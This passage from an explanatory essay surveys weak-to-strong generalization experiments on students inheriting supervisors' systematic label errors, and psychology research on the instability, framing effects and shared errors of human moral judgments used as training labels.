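plus a further term that is never negative. A small η lets the supervisor's bias through, while a large one preserves the original model's failure to use the right concept. If the two biases have equal squared size, these terms never add up to less than half of it, whatever η is. But if the supervisor's errors are random noise around the right answers, fine-tuning with η at zero has no bias and merely needs more data.

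This result is less favourable than the misfit theorem, partly because it assumes that the student can express the supervisor's bias, like the 9 in the earlier example, so nothing filters that bias out.

Somerstep and colleagues propose refining the supervisor's labels before training on them. They put some of the supervisor's answers in GPT-3.5's prompt as examples and had it answer the remaining questions to produce the refined labels. GPT-3.5 copied the style of the examples but supplied its own facts. For example, it named Paul Newman in pirate language.

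Refinement works here because the supervisor's factual errors are unrelated to the pirate persona, so GPT-3.5 could infer the persona correctly from answers that were wrong about films. The proof likewise assumes that the supervisor's labels resemble the right concept and none of the other concepts in the model. Moral labels may well violate this assumption. Pretraining text contains plenty of writing by people who share the prejudice of the raters in the bread-theft example, so a model that infers a point of view from the raters' labels may infer the prejudiced one. Its refined labels would then apply the prejudice more reliably than the raters did.

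Even without that problem, refinement leaves some error. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) proved that neither ordinary fine-tuning nor label refinement converges on the right answers as the data grow (that is, neither is consistent) in their theoretical model. Fine-tuning mixes two biased sources, the original model and the weak labels, so the result is generally biased too. Refinement depends on the model's inference about which concept the examples illustrate. If that inference is right 80 per cent of the time, the other 20 per cent of the refined labels come from wrong concepts, and refining more questions in the same way does not change that share.

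The same team did find a consistent procedure, which uses both the original model and the weak labels. They describe it as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. This result shows that the obstacle is not always a lack of information, although the proof assumes that the model already contains the right concept.

### Which assumptions fit moral labels

A large language model can plausibly represent the moral truth, or something close to it, if that truth depends on things people write about, such as harm, consent and intention. Nobody can confirm this without knowing what the truth is. Researchers can train the model on a careful panel's verdicts and see how well it learns them, but success would show only that the model can represent the panel's views.

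Researchers can more easily investigate whether the student can represent the labellers' errors. They can write pairs of stories that differ only in a name and see whether a trained model predicts the difference in human verdicts. If it does, the student can represent that pattern and will probably keep it. Researchers still need to make a moral judgment to call the pattern an error, because people sometimes have good reasons for judging cases differently. A student is least likely to be able to represent moral errors caused by carelessness or passing moods, while prejudices that can be stated in a sentence are among the easiest to represent.

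The assumption that pretraining helps is only partly plausible. A model trained on historical writing has been exposed to the arguments of abolitionists as well as defenders of slavery, but when most labellers share an error, their labels still favour the majority's view.

Charikar and colleagues speculate that a student could learn from several supervisors and discard the flaws of each. Li and Cai show why this would not expose a flaw that all the supervisors share. The labels would look the same if the supervisors had no shared flaw and the truth were different, so comparing supervisors reveals how their errors differ but not what those errors have in common.

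The ambiguity also means that labels alone may not show whether a student has improved at all. Li and Cai describe two worlds with the same cases, labels and trained students. In one, training on the first supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3, and in the other it increases the error by 1. A method that uses only the labels has the same inputs in both worlds, so in at least one of them it will be wrong about whether training helped at least half the time.

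Clean labels resolve the ambiguity, and few may be needed. The number needed to choose among m supervisors depends on at most m − 1 unresolved differences between the students they would produce, regardless of the students' size. A developer could therefore use a small set of trustworthy verdicts to decide which groups of labellers to rely on. The verdicts would have to be right on the cases where the students disagree, and for moral questions those are likely to be the contested cases.

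A researcher who knows how the supervisors go wrong can manage with fewer of those clean labels. If she knows the rule by which each supervisor turns the truth into labels, she can work backwards from the labels to part of the truth. She might be able to write that rule down for a small model with a known training procedure, but for human labellers she would have to learn it from studies of moral judgment.

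## Experiments that give the supervisor a systematic error

According to the misfit theorem, a student keeps the supervisor's mistakes that it can express and drops the rest. The natural mistakes of a small language model are a poor test of this, because nobody knows how many of them follow a rule. Some researchers have therefore built supervisors whose mistakes follow a known pattern. Others have looked for one undesirable pattern in a supervisor's answers and checked whether the student learned it.

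### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

In an appendix to their paper, Burns and colleagues kept the labels' accuracy fixed and changed only the kind of mistake. They ran school science questions through a mid-sized model of the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. The student and its supervisors were linear classifiers trained on these lists. The student could use the whole list, but each supervisor could use only the first k numbers. The student could therefore imitate any supervisor perfectly by giving zero weight to the numbers the supervisor lacked.

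Each supervisor learned from 10,000 questions with reference labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the student. The students were only slightly more accurate than those labels. They agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied many of the mistakes.

Suppose a moral supervisor considers who was hurt and how badly, but ignores whether the victim had agreed to the risk. The student has features for all three. A rule that ignores consent fits the supervisor's labels exactly, so using consent cannot improve the student's fit to them, however well the student can detect consent.

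Next, the team randomly flipped reference labels until the set was only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these became much more accurate than the labels. Nothing in the activations could predict a random flip, so the flips largely cancelled out, as in the digit experiments.

The team also combined random and systematic errors by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had apparently removed the random errors but little of the systematic error.

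This makes PGR hard to interpret when labels contain both kinds of mistake. Suppose the supervisor is right on 75 per cent of yes/no questions, its mistakes all follow a rule, and the researchers flip a fifth of its labels at random. The labels are then right 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65 per cent of the time. A student that undoes only the random flips gets back to 75 per cent. If the strong ceiling is 90 per cent, its PGR is 10/25, or 40 per cent, even though it has corrected none of the mistakes that follow a rule. Human moral labels probably contain both slips and prejudices, so a student trained on them could reach a similar PGR and keep every prejudice.

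### Mistakes chosen by rule

Burns and colleagues then moved from linear classifiers to fine-tuned language models. For each dataset they started with the reference labels and flipped as many of them as a weak supervisor would have got wrong. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions where a strong model trained on reference labels was least sure
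- on the questions that this strong model answered correctly with the most confidence

They compared these with the weak supervisor's own labels. All six sets were equally accurate, but the students' results varied widely.

Students also learned some kinds of mistakes faster than others. With random flips, they often kept improving throughout training, but with the weak supervisor's own labels they later began to copy its mistakes. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, the copying began much sooner. Raters who skim long stories and mark them "not wrong" would produce errors of this kind. A network can easily detect a story's length, even though length has nothing to do with whether the act was wrong.

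Some variants use the strong model's confidence to choose which labels to flip. If people misjudge mainly the cases that a pretrained model is also unsure about, the model has no firm answer to counter their labels. The confidence loss would then have little to reinforce, or would reinforce a guess. When the flipped labels are the ones the model is most confident about, it seems more able to keep its original answers, but these flips also follow a pattern. A student could match them by reversing its answer whenever the question looked easy.

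The researchers pointed out that it is trivial to find kinds of error, such as random noise, from which students generalize well. They considered these errors very unlike the human mistakes they ultimately cared about.

### Writing the supervisor's answer into the question

To test an extreme case of easy imitation, Burns and colleagues ended every question by stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct or incorrect, then asking for the student's opinion. The student could match its labels perfectly by repeating the supervisor's verdict.

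Average PGR fell from about 20 per cent on the original questions to 0.2 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 80 per cent to 4.6 per cent with the confidence loss. Results varied considerably between tasks, and the confidence loss still helped in several of them.

The students had the same pretraining in both versions, so they did not lose any knowledge of the subject. They stopped using that knowledge because there was an easier way to fit the labels. This is evidence against the hope that a capable student will correct its supervisor simply because it has the knowledge to do so.

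The test is less informative about how much a student would copy from human moral labels. Repeating a printed answer takes no skill, but predicting what people will think of an unfamiliar story is hard, and a model will sometimes get it wrong. As a model gets better at predicting the majority's verdict from the story alone, its situation becomes more like the one in this experiment, and it may already be close for well-known prejudices.

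### Supervisors with little experience of a minority

Liu and colleagues studied a milder kind of systematic error. Their supervisor learns from reference labels whose only flaw is random noise, but few of its examples come from a minority group. In the standard illustration, most photographs of cows are taken on grass and most photographs of camels in a desert. A classifier trained on these may rely on the background and label a cow on sand as a camel. The link between animal and background is a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data but does not determine the right answer.

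The minority's share can differ between the supervisor's training data (ℓ), the unlabelled cases that the supervisor labels for the student (u) and the test set (t). Liu and colleagues analysed a regression problem in which both models could represent the truth, so that all error came from limited data. In the simplest case, the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of cases to learn from. The errors are then proportional to:

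supervisor: p + (t − ℓ)² × D

student: 1 + (u − ℓ)² × D

D measures how different the groups are. The number p is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of the groups. Suppose p is 3, D is 30, 40 per cent of the supervisor's data came from the minority group, and the test set is balanced. If 40 per cent of the student's cases also come from the minority, the student's error is 1 and the supervisor's is 3.3. If only 10 per cent do, the student's error rises to 3.7, which is worse than the supervisor's.

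A student that cannot represent the supervisor's distinctions between groups in effect averages the supervisor's answers over the mix of groups in its training data. This average is most reliable when that mix matches the one in the supervisor's own training data.

The formulas are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Error on a balanced test set should be the average of the errors on the two groups. With ℓ at 0.4, the last term of the supervisor's formula is 0.16D for the majority and 0.36D for the minority, which average to 0.26D, but the formula gives 0.01D for a balanced set.

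Experiments with photographs mostly support the predicted direction. The team used four datasets, including one of land and water birds against backgrounds of either kind, and paired five pretrained image networks as supervisors and students. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students usually gained more as the minority's share of the unlabelled photographs rose. Students of a supervisor that had learned from skewed data beat it on average when the unlabelled photographs were equally skewed, but their gain shrank as the photographs became more balanced, in seven to nine of the ten pairs on each dataset.

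If labellers know little about a minority, asking them to judge more stories about it may make their errors harder for the student to correct. In these experiments, the equivalent step usually reduced the student's advantage over its supervisor, probably because it added cases of the kind that the supervisor judged worst.

To restore the gains, Liu and colleagues trained each student twice. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they trained it again on the supervisor's labels for only the cases on which it was most confident. They also replaced the usual loss, −ln p, with (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the student's probability for the supervisor's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This reduces the influence of labels that the student considers very unlikely. If the student gives a label a probability of 1 per cent, the usual loss is 4.6, but the new loss with q at 0.7 is about 1.4.

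The second round improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons with ordinary weak-to-strong training. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 21 per cent in relative terms on the bird photographs, 8 per cent on photographs of cats and dogs, and 4 per cent on faces. The method also did better than the confidence loss on the bird photographs. These figures compare the method with ordinary weak-to-strong training, not with training on reference labels, so they do not show how much of the damage it repaired.

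When the supervisor had learned from skewed data and the student's photographs were balanced, the high-confidence cases came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct labels. The second round therefore worked partly by discarding photographs from the minority group. That can help with birds, because a water bird looks much the same on land. It could also help with a moral prejudice, if the student was unsure about the mislabelled stories and could apply what it learned from the others. But if its pretraining text contained the same prejudice, the student might be confident about the mislabelled stories, and the filter would then keep them.

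Liu and colleagues also calculated when a student's errors would be equally large for both groups. If the supervisor and student represent groups in unrelated ways, balanced unlabelled data are enough to make the errors equal, though they may still be large, even when the supervisor's own data were skewed. If the two models represent groups in similar ways, the skew in the supervisor's data also affects the student's fairness. A language model trained on human writing probably represents social groups much as people do, which would put it closer to the second case.

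### Fairness by default and with an added constraint

A student can also inherit a bias between two groups that nobody introduced deliberately. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, trained language models to predict from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured unfairness as the difference between the share of men and the share of women whom a model predicted to earn more than that amount. The supervisor had 14 million parameters and the student 410 million.

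With ordinary training, the student was no fairer than its supervisor. The researchers then added a term to the supervisor's loss that penalized any correlation between a person's sex and the prediction. This made both the supervisor and the student trained on its labels fairer, but the student was still no fairer than the supervisor. The student surpassed its supervisor in fairness only when the researchers added the term to the student's training as well. The confidence loss increased the improvement. Unfairness fell by up to 3 percentage points, a reduction of 60 per cent, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 per cent.

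Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in the version they published the following year. The preprint describes no test of a student trained with the fairness term by an ordinary supervisor, so it is unclear how much the supervisor's own fairness contributed. The student may have become fairer mainly because the researchers trained it directly to be fair.

By contrast, even without any added terms, students were more robust than their supervisors to sentences that the researchers had rewritten in another style or altered to mislead a classifier. A better grasp of language helps a model recognize a favourable film review in Shakespearean English, but there is no particular reason for it to narrow a consistent gap between men and women in the model's labels.

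Even a perfect predictor would have shown a gap on the fairness measure, because men in the census were more likely than women to earn over $50,000. The experiment shows that an undesirable pattern can pass unchanged from supervisor to student. It does not show how many wrong labels the student copied, because the fairness measure does not count mistakes.

### What accuracy reveals about inherited error

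These experiments are consistent with Li and Cai's analysis, in which a supervisor's accuracy poorly predicts how much it helps the student. Even if we know how strongly the supervisors' mistakes are correlated, the student might still inherit all of their error or none of it.

In one simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their usefulness to the student was 0.70 when the supervisors' mistakes had no particular structure, but 0.34 when they did. All the experiments in the paper used artificial data and linear students, so it is still unclear how often accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness in practice. The flipped-label experiments do show that equally accurate labels can produce very different language models.

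| Type of error | Can the student predict it? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | No | The student removed much of it and far exceeded its labels |
| Mistakes of a classifier using part of the student's features | Yes, perfectly | The student copied most of it and gained little |
| The same mistakes with random flips added | Only the classifier's mistakes | The student removed the flips and returned to about the classifier's accuracy |
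| Natural mistakes of a small language model | Partly | The student often improved at first, then began to copy |
| Wrong labels on the longest questions | Yes, easily | The student began to copy much sooner |
| Any mistake, with the supervisor's answer in the question | Yes, by reading it | The student copied nearly all of it (PGR 0.2 per cent) |
| Errors from a shortage of minority examples | Partly, depending on how alike the two models are | Gains shrank when the mix of groups changed, and retraining on confident cases recovered some accuracy |
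| Unequal predictions for men and women | Yes, probably | No change by default, but a reduction when both models had a fairness term |

### Remedies that add information

If the labels and the student's features both allow the same mistake, the information needed to identify it must come from another source. Each of the main remedies uses a different source.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a filter to identify a supervisor's correct answers from the supervisor's internal activations. A developer can't read a human rater's activations, but could record how long each rater took, how sure she said she was, and whether she gave the same verdict a week later. The developer could use these records to catch careless mistakes, but they would be less useful for detecting a sincere prejudice, which a rater may apply quickly, confidently and every time.

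Such a filter also needs examples with known correct answers. If those answers are majority labels, the filter will learn to accept the errors that most people share, so someone would have to supply the right verdicts on the cases that most people get wrong.

The retraining method of Liu and colleagues estimates trust from the student's confidence, so it does not need group labels. It still needed some outside knowledge, because the team kept at most 60 per cent of the cases when the supervisor's data were skewed and the student's were balanced. A developer could apply that limit only if she knew that the supervisor's data were skewed.

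**A list of features that should not matter.** The fairness term in the census experiment worked because the researchers had decided that predictions should not depend on sex. Burns and colleagues observe that most research on biased training data deals with known biases, while a weak supervisor's bias is usually unknown. In a moral case, a legislature, a company or a panel of ethicists could list irrelevant features, such as ethnicity or a foreign-sounding name. The student would then be correcting its labellers on the authority of whoever wrote the list. The list would probably leave out features that its writers and the labellers were both prejudiced about.

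**Supervisors who make different mistakes.** Li and Cai give an exact condition for when adding a supervisor helps. It compares the new supervisor with the best weighted average of the present ones, with no negative weights, and counts only the errors that the student would inherit. The new supervisor helps only if the product of its error and the weighted average's error on the same case is, on average, smaller than the weighted average's mean squared error.

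Suppose the student inherits only the 3-point name bias from the earlier misfit example, so the mean squared error is 9. The condition then gives:

| Newcomer's name bias | Mean product | Does the newcomer help? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points, same direction | 15 | No |
| 3 points, same direction | 9 | No |
| 2 points, same direction | 6 | Yes |
| 3 points, opposite direction | −9 | Yes, and equal weights cancel the bias |

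Someone with the same bias about names adds nothing to the best mixture, even if she is much more careful in every other way. A careless person with the opposite bias could be more useful, as long as her other mistakes don't follow a pattern the student can express.

For moral labels, the useful newcomers might come from another culture or generation, or from the group that the prejudice harms. Recruiting them is feasible, but deciding how much weight to give them is harder, because the condition depends on the labelers' errors and the developer can observe only where labelers disagree.

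A small set of clean labels can show whether a student would improve on its supervisor. Li and Cai simulated a developer who uses randomly chosen clean labels to decide this for each of several supervisors. When all the decisions depended on the same unknown fact, 100 to 110 clean labels were enough to get every decision right nine times in ten, whether there were 2 decisions or 256. When each depended on a different fact, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 decisions to 749 for 256. These totals depend on the noise levels in the simulation, so they are not estimates for moral data.

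Randomly chosen clean labels can miss rare kinds of case. If 1 per cent of stories concern, say, the treatment of prisoners, 100 random clean labels have a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. More labels from the ordinary supervisors would not make up for the missing clean ones. The developer could deliberately choose which cases get clean labels, but she would have to suspect in advance where her labellers go wrong.

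Clean labels may also be useful after training. Training on faulty labels made the right answers easier to find in the activations of OpenAI's student models, and Burns and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) for models trained on biased labels. A developer might therefore need clean labels only to train a small classifier on those activations, not to retrain the whole model.

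In all of these experiments, the researchers had reference labels. For moral questions, those labels would have to come from people, perhaps a panel with more time, more facts and a duty to give reasons. Its verdicts should correct errors caused by haste or ignorance. But if the panel shares a moral error with the labellers, its verdicts will confirm the error, and the student will have no sign that anything is wrong.

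## Studies of how human moral judgments go wrong

A student can avoid copying its supervisor's errors when nothing in the case predicts them, but it tends to copy the errors it can predict. Whether it can correct moral labels therefore depends on how predictable people's moral errors are. Psychologists have asked people to judge the same case twice, in different words or in a different order, and the results give some idea of how much of the error follows a pattern.

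### Finding errors without an answer key

Suppose a woman says on Monday that it is wrong to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. A week later she reads the same story and says it is not wrong. We know that one of her verdicts is mistaken, even if we don't know which. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, applies the same reasoning to wording. The wording of a story cannot change whether the act in it was wrong, so anyone who would condemn the act under one wording and excuse it under an equivalent one must be mistaken in one of those verdicts.

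This test detects only errors that vary, so it would miss the error of a man who condemns every interracial marriage whenever and however he is asked.

### How often people reverse their own verdicts

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (*How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, 2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six dilemmas in which somebody could sacrifice one person to save five. About a week later, the participants judged the dilemmas again in the same order, with only the characters' names changed. On average, 49 per cent changed their rating on a seven-point scale, and 14 per cent moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. These reversals ranged from 8 per cent for a dilemma about a transplant to 20 per cent for one called "Gas".

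Most reversals do not seem to have come from reconsidering the dilemmas. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for fewer than a fifth of the reversals. When the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had already reversed were more likely to reverse again, which one would not expect if they had found a good reason to change their judgment.

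We can use these figures to estimate how often people slip. If everyone has a settled verdict and departs from it with probability q on each occasion, a person's two answers differ with probability 2q(1−q), which equals 14 per cent when q is about 8 per cent. But slips may be concentrated on certain cases. At the extreme, 28 per cent of verdicts would be coin tosses and the rest would never vary, which also gives 14 per cent reversals. Half of the tosses would be wrong, making the slip rate 14 per cent. Random error therefore probably affects between 8 and 14 per cent of verdicts on these dilemmas. Some of it may be carelessness with an online survey, but careless answers also end up in training sets.

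Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that the distorting influences on a person's verdicts mostly average out over several dilemmas. They point to the overall correlation of 0.66 between the first and second ratings, which matches an earlier result by Helzer and colleagues. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the earlier figure compared each person's average over five dilemmas, and those averages should have been steadier than single ratings if the distortions cancelled. However, the earlier study used cruder yes/no answers, which may have hidden some of the improvement. Averaging over many people is more likely to work, because one person's momentary slip has little to do with another's.

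### How far labellers disagree

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, report agreement figures for three large collections of moral annotations. The annotators decided whether a text expressed a value such as care or loyalty, which is a different task from deciding whether somebody acted wrongly. The measure of agreement, for a yes/no label, is twice the share of matching pairs of answers minus one, so it converts easily into percentages:

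| Texts | Annotators | Pairs that agree on each value |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 23 trained annotators | 76–86% |
| Reddit comments | 6 trained coders | 82–92% |
| News passages | 654 online contributors | 67–72% |

Two people answering at random would agree half the time. If every disagreement came from independent mistakes, the trained annotators' 86 per cent agreement would mean that each was wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and the online contributors' 67 per cent would mean an error rate of about 21 per cent.

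Much moral disagreement is too persistent to come from slips. In a trolley study that Demaree-Cotton cites, 46 to 48 per cent of participants thought it acceptable to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Two people picked at random from that group would disagree about half the time. Yet only 10 per cent of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reversed their verdict on the footbridge dilemma within a week. The two studies used different questions and participants, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most people who disagree about the footbridge keep disagreeing.

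A learner that sees only the story and the label cannot tell persistent disagreement from occasional mistakes. About 47 per cent of respondents approve of pushing the man, so if the question has a right answer, at least that share of the labels is wrong. Replacing each label with the majority's answer corrects all the errors if the majority is right, but otherwise raises the error rate from 53 to 100 per cent.

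Annotators can also overlook the same moral value in a text. Skorski and Landowska used a statistical model to estimate the correct labels and each annotator's error rates. They estimated that annotators missed a value 53 per cent of the time when a text expressed it, but reported one only 10 per cent of the time when it was absent. If most annotators overlook a value, the majority label will wrongly mark it as absent. Skorski and Landowska also selected posts in which language models found far more moral content than people had, including some in which no annotator had found any. An independent expert agreed with the language models on most of these posts. Because the posts were selected for this disagreement, they do not show how common shared oversights are.

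### Wording and order

In the best-known test of wording, participants choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. In the first version, one programme will save 200 people and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600. The second version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths, so 400 people will die under one and there is a one-third chance that nobody will die under the other. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, 72 per cent favoured the certain outcome in the first version and 22 per cent in the second.

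McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments of this general kind, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each version to a different group, the average effect was half a standard deviation. But there were too few small studies with weak results, presumably because many were never published. Correcting for the missing studies reduced the estimate to 0.22 standard deviations.

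If people's leanings follow a bell curve and a neutral wording would split them evenly, an effect of 0.5 shifts the split to about 60–40 in either direction, and an effect of 0.22 shifts it to about 54–46. So if the lower estimate is right, wording changes the majority label only when people are already almost evenly divided.

About 85 per cent of the results in the meta-analysis came from the disease problem or variants of it, so it provides less evidence about other moral cases. Demaree-Cotton left such studies out of her review because choosing a programme is different from judging an act. A person who thinks the two programmes equally good could also choose either without making a moral mistake.

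Her review covers studies that asked for moral verdicts, mostly after presenting similar cases in different orders. The table gives some of the results.

| Judgment | One order | Opposite order | Does the majority change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating a friend is worse than cheating a stranger | 88% | 66% | No |
| A harmful act is worse than a harmful omission | 66% | 39% | Yes |
| Diverting the trolley is acceptable | 94% | 78% | No |
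| Killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect (philosophers) | 62% | 46% | Yes |
| Pushing the man off the footbridge is acceptable | 46% | 48% | No |

Across the 30 statistically significant effects in the review, the average gap between versions was 20 percentage points. Demaree-Cotton concludes that a randomly chosen person would have given the same verdict in the other version about 80 per cent of the time. She thinks this level of consistency may be reliable enough for everyday purposes.

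McDonald and colleagues object that a gap between two groups given different versions of a question shows only the net change. If 60 per cent of one group approve and 40 per cent of the other do, perhaps only 20 per cent of people would switch if given the other version. But perhaps everyone would, with 60 per cent switching from approval to disapproval and 40 per cent switching the other way. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers need to give both versions to the same people. Even if only 20 per cent would switch, many of the other 80 per cent could be consistently wrong.

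For a training set, the size of the gap an irrelevant influence produces matters less than whether the majority verdict changes. By a count of Demaree-Cotton's figures, the majority changed in 9 of the 30 cases. In the other 21, many individual verdicts changed but the majority label stayed the same.

Some irrelevant influences on moral judgment are weak outside the dilemmas that experiments use most often. People who read a dilemma in a foreign language are somewhat more willing to sacrifice one person for several. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. For everyday moral situations, the effect was 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. Demaree-Cotton similarly expects wording and order to matter less for familiar questions on which people hold strong views,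 but notes that researchers still need to confirm this for moral judgments.

### Whether expertise helps

Earlier sections suggested that a panel of careful specialists could provide better labels. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. In a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

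Participants rated acts from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). On average, they rated diverting the trolley 3.2 when they saw that case first and 4.2 when they saw it after a case in which somebody pushed or dropped a person in front of the trolley. The order shifted the average by 0.62 standard deviations, from slightly good to slightly bad. It had a much smaller effect on ratings of pushing the man, at 0.18 standard deviations.

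In versions of the disease problem, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the risky programme when the outcomes were described as deaths and 32 per cent when they were described as lives saved, compared with 83 and 43 per cent of the other academics. Neither the delay nor specialist knowledge of the dilemmas detectably reduced the effects, and philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion did no better. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that order affects moral philosophers.

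The psychologist David Mandel has offered a more charitable explanation of the disease results. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The two descriptions would then give different information, so it would be reasonable to respond to them with different choices. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording had less effect when participants had just seen a similar problem described the other way, and that experts who knew the intended meaning should have shown a smaller effect. They accept that another rational explanation may exist.

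If the usual interpretation is right, a large panel of philosophers would vote by a wide margin for the risky programme under one description and for the safe one under the other.

### Acts and omissions, numbers and groups

Many people judge causing harm more harshly than allowing the same harm. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and put the average difference at 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77). The order in which people read about the two cases also affects this judgment. In two experiments by Haidt and Baron that Demaree-Cotton reports, 80 and 66 per cent of participants judged the act worse than the omission when they read about the omission first, but only 50 and 39 per cent did when they read about the act first.

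People can also be insensitive to numbers. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Economists dispute what such surveys measure, and in some others the answers do rise with the quantity. The survey also asked for payments, not moral verdicts. Such insensitivity would do little harm to yes/no labels, since killing either 2,000 or 200,000 birds through negligence is presumably wrong. It would matter for labels that score how bad an act is, because if nearly everyone's scores barely rise with the number of victims, averaging them would not correct the error.

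The tendency to favour one's own group is well documented in behaviour. *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) found that people cooperate more with members of their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. Evidence about data labels is harder to interpret. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, cites a finding that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own race. It also describes a study of tweets from Chicago in which community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student annotators did.

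When two groups give opposite verdicts on the same post, one must be mistaken if the question has a right answer, but the disagreement alone does not show which. The community members may have been overprotective, or they may have understood threats that the students missed.

### Errors that whole societies share

For much of recorded history, most people who left a written opinion on slavery accepted it. If a developer had collected labels from the free citizens of such a society, a large majority would have labeled a story about buying a household slave "not wrong", and rewording the story would hardly have changed that. A critic might have asked the citizens whether it would be acceptable to enslave *them*, but they could have answered that they differed from slaves in some way that mattered. To show that they were inconsistent, the critic would have had to show that the difference was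 morally irrelevant, which was the point in dispute.

The consistency test does reveal a shared moral error when we apply it across centuries. Past and present majorities give opposite verdicts on the same act, so at least one of them is wrong. This assumes only that the right verdict does not depend on when someone gives it.

The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our society is probably committing some grave wrong without recognizing it. One of his arguments is inductive. Nearly every past society did terrible things that most of its members thought acceptable, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were an exception. His other argument is that a society can go badly wrong in many ways, such as misjudging whose interests count or what it owes to people in other countries or to later generations, and it must avoid all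 of these errors to avoid catastrophe. A society with a 95 per cent chance of being right about each of ten independent questions would have only about a 60 per cent chance of being right about all ten.

Two objections to Williams's inductive argument make a shared error less probable, but neither gives much reason to think that present majority labels contain none. The first is that modern societies have more education, freer debate and a record of past mistakes to learn from. The second is that the ten questions are unlikely to be independent, since a society that reasons well about one may reason well about others. Williams's argument also does not identify the error, so a developer could not use it to correct any labels.

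### Dissenters in the data

Past societies also contained people who disagreed. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a petition against slavery, and the Quaker meetings that received it declined to act. Verdicts like the settlers' might make up 5 per cent of the labels in the imaginary dataset on slavery. A learner trained on the pooled labels would still answer "not wrong". If the developer used only the majority labels, the dissenting ones would be discarded before training began.

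Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, criticize the usual practice of treating such dissent as noise. They point out that someone far from the average label is biased in the statistical sense, but the average itself may reflect a social prejudice. They also cite research in which people who build datasets could not tell minority opinions from careless work. Munir and colleagues add that annotators often report losing pay when their answers depart from the instructions or the consensus. If workers expect this, they have a reason to give the answer they think others will give, which makes the labels more alike than the opinions behind them.

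If the developer recorded who supplied each label, it could separate a steady minority view from carelessness. Careless errors are scattered across all sorts of stories, whereas a principled opponent of slavery consistently condemns stories about it. A labeller who slips 8 per cent of the time has about a one in 2,000 chance of condemning three out of three such stories by accident. Researchers have built models that predict individual annotators' answers.

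However, a minority isn't right just because its judgments are consistent. Somebody who thinks that left-handed people deserve no legal protection might be just as consistent as an abolitionist. A learner can use the dissenting labels to represent what the minority believes, but whether those labels are also evidence of what is morally true depends on something outside them, such as the quality of the dissenters' arguments.

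### When the supposed error is not one

Some of the patterns that psychologists call biases may be sound moral distinctions. Many philosophers, for example, hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Among the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, between 54 and 58 per cent thought it worse to save people by killing one person than by allowing one to die, whichever cases they had seen first. If the distinction is sound, a student that "corrected" it would be adding an error. With the specialists so evenly divided, a developer has no consensus to rely on. The order effects still show that some verdicts about acts and omissions are mistaken, because whether the distinction is sound cannot depend on whether people read about the omission first.

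The same goes for partiality. Most people think cheating a friend is worse than cheating a stranger, which is consistent with many moral theories, since friendship creates special duties. But few would defend a similar preference for people with familiar-sounding names.

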